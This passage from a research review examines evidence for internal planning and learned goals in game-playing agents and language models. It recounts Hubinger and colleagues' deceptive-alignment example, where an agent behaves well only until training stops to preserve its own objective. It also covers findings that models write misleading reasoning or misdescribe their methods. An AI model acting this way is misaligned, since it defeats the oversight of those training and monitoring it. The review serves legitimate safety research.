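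That assessment is fair, but it judges the chess work by a demanding use. In episode 38.3 of AXRP, Jenner mentioned a more modest use, which is a general method for telling whether a network plans internally and roughly where. Such a method would be valuable even if the planner had no separable goal. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that it would help to distinguish different kinds of internal reasoning because they might raise different safety concerns.

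### Danger without search

Abram Demski draws one such distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), between two processes that people call optimization. Selection generates options, evaluates them and keeps the best, as a chess engine does with lines of play. Control acts on the world as events unfold, as a thermostat or a guided missile does, and cannot try out an option before committing to it. In *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* (2020), he applies the distinction to trained networks, some of which might steer effectively towards a goal without searching for ways to reach it.

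On this view, the Sokoban agent does some selection, because it plans routes and discards bad ones before it moves a box. The cheese-maze agents might be pure controllers, since a rule that turns towards the corner at each junction could explain much of what they do. They still pursue the wrong goal competently enough to reach it.

A safety test that checked only for internal search could therefore pass a network with a badly misgeneralized goal. Hubinger and colleagues worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they say in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such optimization.

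People disagree about whether to call such failures inner alignment problems. Hubinger and colleagues use *inner alignment* to mean the task of matching a mesa-objective to the base objective. A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* would reserve the term for cases in which something manipulates a network's imperfect internal search. The commenter would class the rest as either a badly chosen training objective or a failure to generalize that is not specific to mesa-optimizers. The cheese-maze agents clearly failed to generalize. Calling this an inner alignment failure in Hubinger and colleagues' sense would require evidence that the agents search internally, and nobody has yet looked for that evidence.

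### Doubts about explicit goals

Some researchers doubt that training will produce explicit objectives. Alexander Turner, one of the researchers on the cheese-maze study, argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this gives an agent no general reason to represent and pursue reward. He expects trained agents to have many influences on their decisions, each active in certain contexts, rather than one objective that ranks every outcome.

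The cheese-maze agent, with its two competing tendencies, fits this description well. But its training almost guaranteed a mixture, since both tendencies earned reward. An agent trained with an unambiguous goal might be more unified.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a related objection in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They mainly argue against the claim that advanced AI will probably scheme against its developers because so many possible goals would lead it to do so. Hubinger and colleagues reason similarly that if many objectives fit the training data, most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. Belrose and Pope reply that the same kind of counting would imply that neural networks fail on new data, since far more of the functions that fit the training data do badly on new data than do well, yet in practice networks often generalize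 well. They also reject the idea of a goal as a distinct internal object, separate from the patterns in a system's behaviour.

Their first point is a strong objection to simply counting possible objectives, because the objective a network learns depends on which is easiest for training to produce, and a count does not reveal that. The cheese-maze result shows that a network can competently pursue an unintended goal, but an experimenter arranged the training to make this likely, so the result provides little evidence of how often to expect it.

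The game networks give only partial support to the second point. No study has isolated an explicit objective in them, which is what Belrose and Pope would predict. But few experiments were designed to find one, and Taufeeque and colleagues searched for the values of individual plans with probes that could easily have missed them. The Sokoban results also show that networks can learn internal structures much more distinct than their behaviour requires. A sceptic could have described the agent's plans as mere patterns in its play before researchers found the plans in particular channels and changed the agent's moves by editing them.

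Changing one activation in the cheese channels often redirected the agent across many mazes, which would be unexpected if its goal were only a pattern in its behaviour. But the edit was less reliable than moving the real cheese, and the two should work equally well if the goal were a single object in the network. The network therefore has something like a goal in one place, along with other influences that the edit does not reach.

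### What game networks can test

Game-playing networks are convenient for studying these questions because the base objective is known exactly, the networks are small enough to examine weight by weight, and experimenters can produce as many unusual levels as they need. Taufeeque and colleagues released their Sokoban models for this reason and suggest that understanding how networks represent their objectives could help detect or correct goal misgeneralization.

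Researchers have found planning in a Sokoban agent and wrong goals in other agents, but have not yet shown both in the same agent. An experimenter could look for both by giving Sokoban the ambiguity of the cheese maze. Each target in the training levels would lie beside a tile of a distinctive colour, and the coloured tiles in the test levels would lie elsewhere. If the agent then pushed boxes to squares beside the coloured tiles, and probes detected those routes before the first push, it would be planning towards a wrong goal. Researchers could then try to correct that goal with a single edit that changes the agent's plans on every level, as FAR.AI's programme requires.

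The same setup could test a prediction about computing time. Hubinger and colleagues expect a time limit to make mesa-optimizers less common, but those that do arise more likely to pursue proxies, because a network with a good proxy doesn't have to work out what leads to reward. The limit is easy to vary in a DRC, since its designers choose how many times the layers run before each action. Researchers could train agents with one, three or nine runs per action on the ambiguous levels, then compare how well they plan and how often they follow the coloured tiles.

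These networks are not capable of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that most concerns Hubinger and colleagues. A deceptively aligned network behaves well in training only to prevent training from changing its objective. Their example is an agent on a small grid whose objective is to reach corner B, while training rewards corner A. The agent plays five rounds, and training can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times.

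To reason like this, the agent needs an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights. It also needs to model the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and to expect the threat of modification to end. A Sokoban agent observes only walls, boxes, targets and its own position, and chess, Go and maze networks likewise get no information about training or the people who run it. Experiments on these networks can show whether a method finds a plan or a misplaced goal in a network that has no reason to hide either, but not whether the method would still work on a network that has such a reason.

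## Planning inside language models and what carries over

Like Leela, a language model computes each choice in a single forward pass. It reads the text so far, gives every possible next token a probability, adds one token to the text and repeats. For most of its training, it only has to predict the next token of existing text. Planning can still help with this, because some tokens, such as the words leading up to a rhyme, are hard to predict without an idea of what comes later.

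### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, writes couplets. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to improvise, looking for a word that fitted both the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the line.

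To trace why the model chose "rabbit", the researchers approximated parts of it with 30 million features. Some of the features that contributed most to the choice were active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

The researchers then edited these features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". The comparison beginning with "like" disappeared too, so the planned word had influenced the words before it. When the researchers replaced both candidates with "green", the edit affected the last word only if they made it at the newline.

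They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, injecting "green" after "The silver moon casts its gentle light" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

These edits correspond to steering the Sokoban agent. They are strong evidence that the model uses the planned word, but they don't show that it evaluates its plans. The model wrote a sensible line towards "green" even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". In the carrot example, Haiku had two candidates, but the experiments don't show that it compared the lines they would lead to. The features also represent only the end of the line, not the sequence of words that leads there.

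Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published those cases.

### Predicting later tokens and preparing for them

Earlier researchers had asked whether a model's activations contain any information about later tokens. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used the activations of the language model GPT-J-6B at a single token to try to predict what it would write two or more tokens later. At some layers, their predictions matched the model's later output with over 48% accuracy.

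A probe can predict a language model's later tokens even when the model does no planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Many of its later tokens are predictable, but the model only has to continue the pattern.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model's internal state at one token might contain information useful for predicting later ones. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one token because later tokens will need it. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that help predict the next token happen to be useful later too. The researchers compared ordinary models with "myopic" ones, whose training does not adjust the computation at one token to improve predictions at later ones. If pre-caching matters, the myopic models should do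 worse. The difference was small for models the size of GPT-2 but noticeable in larger ones.

### Which models plan

Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans only if its representation of a later word has two effects. It must cause the model to write that word (*forward planning*) and to write earlier words that fit it (*backward planning*). In one of their tasks, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and should write "an" only if "accountant" comes next.

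The experiments used Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In the largest model, features for words such as "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. Where models had wrongly written "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features had no such effect.

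This is planning one word ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. When they steered the two largest models towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. Without steering, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. To test whether the rest of the second line had prepared for the new rhyme, they removed its last word and had the steered model supply it again. The model produced the new rhyme about as often when the second line had been written without steering, so the steered line had not helped. The models seem to write most of the second line with little planning, then use the first line to choose the rhyme.

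Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and came to a more positive conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Their steering changed the rhyme in all 23. They also gave each model the second line it had written, with the first line and the final word removed. The models completed the line with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line already favoured that rhyme.

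Both studies support planning a few words ahead, but neither shows that most of these models plan a whole line, as Haiku sometimes does. The last word of the first line was the only position where steering worked in every model, typically in the lower layers. An edit there is close to changing the word the model has just read, so any model that can rhyme should respond to it. The few words before a rhyme can also lead to it, since "in the" makes "night" more likely. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that prepare short phrases of this kind.

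Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for a plan at the newline after the first line of a couplet in 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme at that point in the largest model of each family. The researchers then replaced the activations at the newline, in all layers at once, with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of its completions, while no other model did so in more than 7%. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads that copy the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the newline.

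Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast is large. As with some of the Sokoban probes, the information was readable in networks that made little use of it. The other models may still plan, because they can look up the rhyme in the first line whenever they need it.

A single model can also plan in some places and improvise in others. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Haiku's carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only just before that word, so the model had improvised. On programming tasks, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. In one task where it planned, sorting a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma after the list's name, which left room for the instruction to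 sort by element 1 (Python counts from 0). Suppressing an early feature for that "1" made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

### How many steps, and how many routes

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how long a chain of reasoning a model can carry out in one pass, which rhymes do not show. They used graphs in which several branches of equal length start from one central node. The model receives the connections and the last node of one branch, and has to name the first node on that branch. Nothing near the centre identifies the right branch, so the model has to trace it.

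The researchers trained each model on one branch length, giving it the correct answers but no intermediate steps. A small transformer learned to trace branches of three steps, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to trace five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not train, reached seven when they put examples in the prompt and switched off its written reasoning. Each figure is the longest branch on which the model performed reliably above chance, so it may still make many mistakes at that length.

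The limit exists partly because the method is hard to discover. Models trained on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some trained on five-step problems could handle eight steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps from a mixture of easy and hard problems. The attention patterns of their own small transformer suggest that it works backwards from the target, as the tree transformer does.

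There is less evidence about whether models consider alternatives. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on graphs with two correct paths and a decoy. They then measured how much information the activations before the answer shared with each path. In the easier graphs, the activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path the model did not write as with the decoy. In the harder graphs, the ratio was 1.45 for a model with standard training.

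The researchers did not intervene on these activations, so the model may not use the information. A model that marked every node that can reach the goal, without comparing two paths, would also give this result. The "rabbit" and "habit" experiment is better evidence that a model considers alternatives, because suppressing one candidate led the model to use the other.

### Arithmetic without a standard procedure

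Arithmetic is a useful comparison because it can be done with a short, exact procedure, and language models are trained on many descriptions of that procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) nevertheless concludes that they use a "bag of heuristics". It describes individual neurons as following simple rules, such as activating when the result falls in a certain range or matches a certain digit pattern.

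Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95.

Addition doesn't involve choosing between actions, so this is not direct evidence against planning. But correct answers don't show which method produced them, and neither does strong play in chess. The heuristics can also be quite general, as in the dispute about Leela. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also helped Haiku predict the publication year of a journal's volume 36, where the journal's numbering implied adding 36 to 1959.

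### Learning from examples in the prompt

Some researchers argue that language models contain learned optimizers of a different kind. A model can often handle a new case after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, even though its weights stay the same. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that the model does this by imitating gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network's weights, within its forward pass.

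Suppose the prompt contains *N* pairs of numbers (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) and then a new *x*. The simplest model of the data is *y* = *wx*, with the error

*L*(*w*) = (1/2*N*) Σ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent from *w* = 0, with step size η, gives *w* = (η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. The prediction for the new *x* is then

*wx* = (η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ*x*)

This is a weighted sum of the *y*ᵢ, where each weight depends on the product of *x*ᵢ and the new *x*. A simplified attention layer computes this kind of sum, so one layer can do one step. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, *w* becomes 2, and the prediction for *x* = 3 is 6.

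*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the idea to sequence prediction, where the network refines a temporary model of the sequence as it reads more tokens. Both papers call this mesa-optimization because the network reduces an error that it computes internally.

Gradient descent on examples in the prompt chooses values of *w* that fit those examples, whereas a planner chooses actions according to what it predicts will happen if it takes them. In an unfamiliar version of Sokoban, gradient descent could help a network learn how boxes move, but the network would still need another process to decide where to push them.

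The evidence is also limited to simple cases. The 2022 paper studied simplified transformers and presents its results as probably only part of the explanation for how models learn from prompts. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, calls the evidence overwhelming for simple supervised tasks but says researchers had hardly investigated more complex ones.

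### From games to general systems

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) treats look-ahead in the chess network Leela as a hint that planning may arise generally in models trained on sequences. Leela doesn't fit this argument well, because it learned to evaluate positions rather than continue sequences.

The similarities between the mechanisms are a better reason to generalize, because networks with very different tasks can evidently learn to let a later step influence an earlier one. The Sokoban network extends routes back from targets, the tree transformer works up the tree from the goal, and Haiku chooses words that lead to its rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering's effect in four examples, much as one head in Leela often connects the third move to the first.

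Several features of the games make planning easier to learn, or easier to find, than it would be elsewhere:

- **Fixed rules.** A push in Sokoban always has the same effect, so a few weights can represent it. Adding a word to a text also has a simple effect on the text, which may help models plan rhymes. The effect of that text on a reader is much harder to predict.
- **Full information.** The Sokoban and chess networks see the whole board. An assistant repairing a large program may not know what the files contain, so its plan has to include finding out. None of the game experiments tested this.
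- **A matching layout.** The Sokoban network stores the plan for a square at that square, which told researchers where to look. Text has no reserved place for a word that the model has not yet written, so a failure to find a plan is weaker evidence there.

Games also require look-ahead much more often than ordinary text does. One bad push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, whereas most words in ordinary text need little preparation. Probes that Ma and Rui trained on general text were no better at predicting eight tokens ahead than a baseline that used only word frequencies.

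Training on existing text further reduces the pressure to plan. If a model fails to predict "an", the text supplies the word anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its mistakes. In this respect, a language model trained with reinforcement learning is closer to the Sokoban agent.

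Leela was trained on the output of a search program, unlike the Sokoban agent and language models. But language models are trained on text that people often planned. A poet who chooses the rhyme first writes a line that leads up to it, and a model trained on many such lines may learn to do the same.

The game results make it more plausible that general systems plan internally, but they provide little evidence about how often or how far ahead those systems plan. Leela sometimes overrides the move its look-ahead supports, so a plan that researchers find in a language model may also not determine the model's output.

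### Planning in written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each token a model writes becomes input for the next pass, so the model can store a partial result in the text and build on it, much as the Sokoban agent carries an unfinished plan in its memory. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained models to write out the path back from the target, the models solved graphs of 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

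A model can plan in its text, in its activations, or in both. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used probes to test how early a model's activations reveal its final answer. In one task, the model had to determine whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The probes' accuracy stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. On some easier tasks, the probes detected rough signs of the answer from the start.

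These probes don't show which information the model uses, but its performance supports the same conclusion. Without written steps, the models did little better than guessing on the counting task, so they must depend on those steps there. The result also held for a model trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. But that model could write out its steps during training, so the training put little pressure on it to plan further ahead in its activations.

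Written reasoning steps are less trustworthy when the model can reach an answer without them. Maar and colleagues cite a finding by Turpin and colleagues (2023) that models pushed towards a wrong answer by a hint in the prompt often write reasoning that justifies it, and note that newer reasoning models do this too. They interpret this as planning, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes steps that lead to it. A reader's comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post about the Haiku research, also compares this to rhyming. But the hint stays in the prompt while the model writes, so it could bias each step separately without any planning.

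A model can also describe its method wrongly without any such pressure. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but their analysis had found the two parallel estimates. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis argue that if models can plan only a few steps internally, they will have to write out more complex plans, so reading their reasoning would be more useful to overseers. This argument is reasonable for plans that require a long chain of dependent steps, but less reassuring for short ones, since a model may need very little depth to choose a conclusion and write towards it. The visible text may also be incomplete. The tree transformer used commas as working memory, so a token that looks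 like punctuation to a reader can carry part of the computation.
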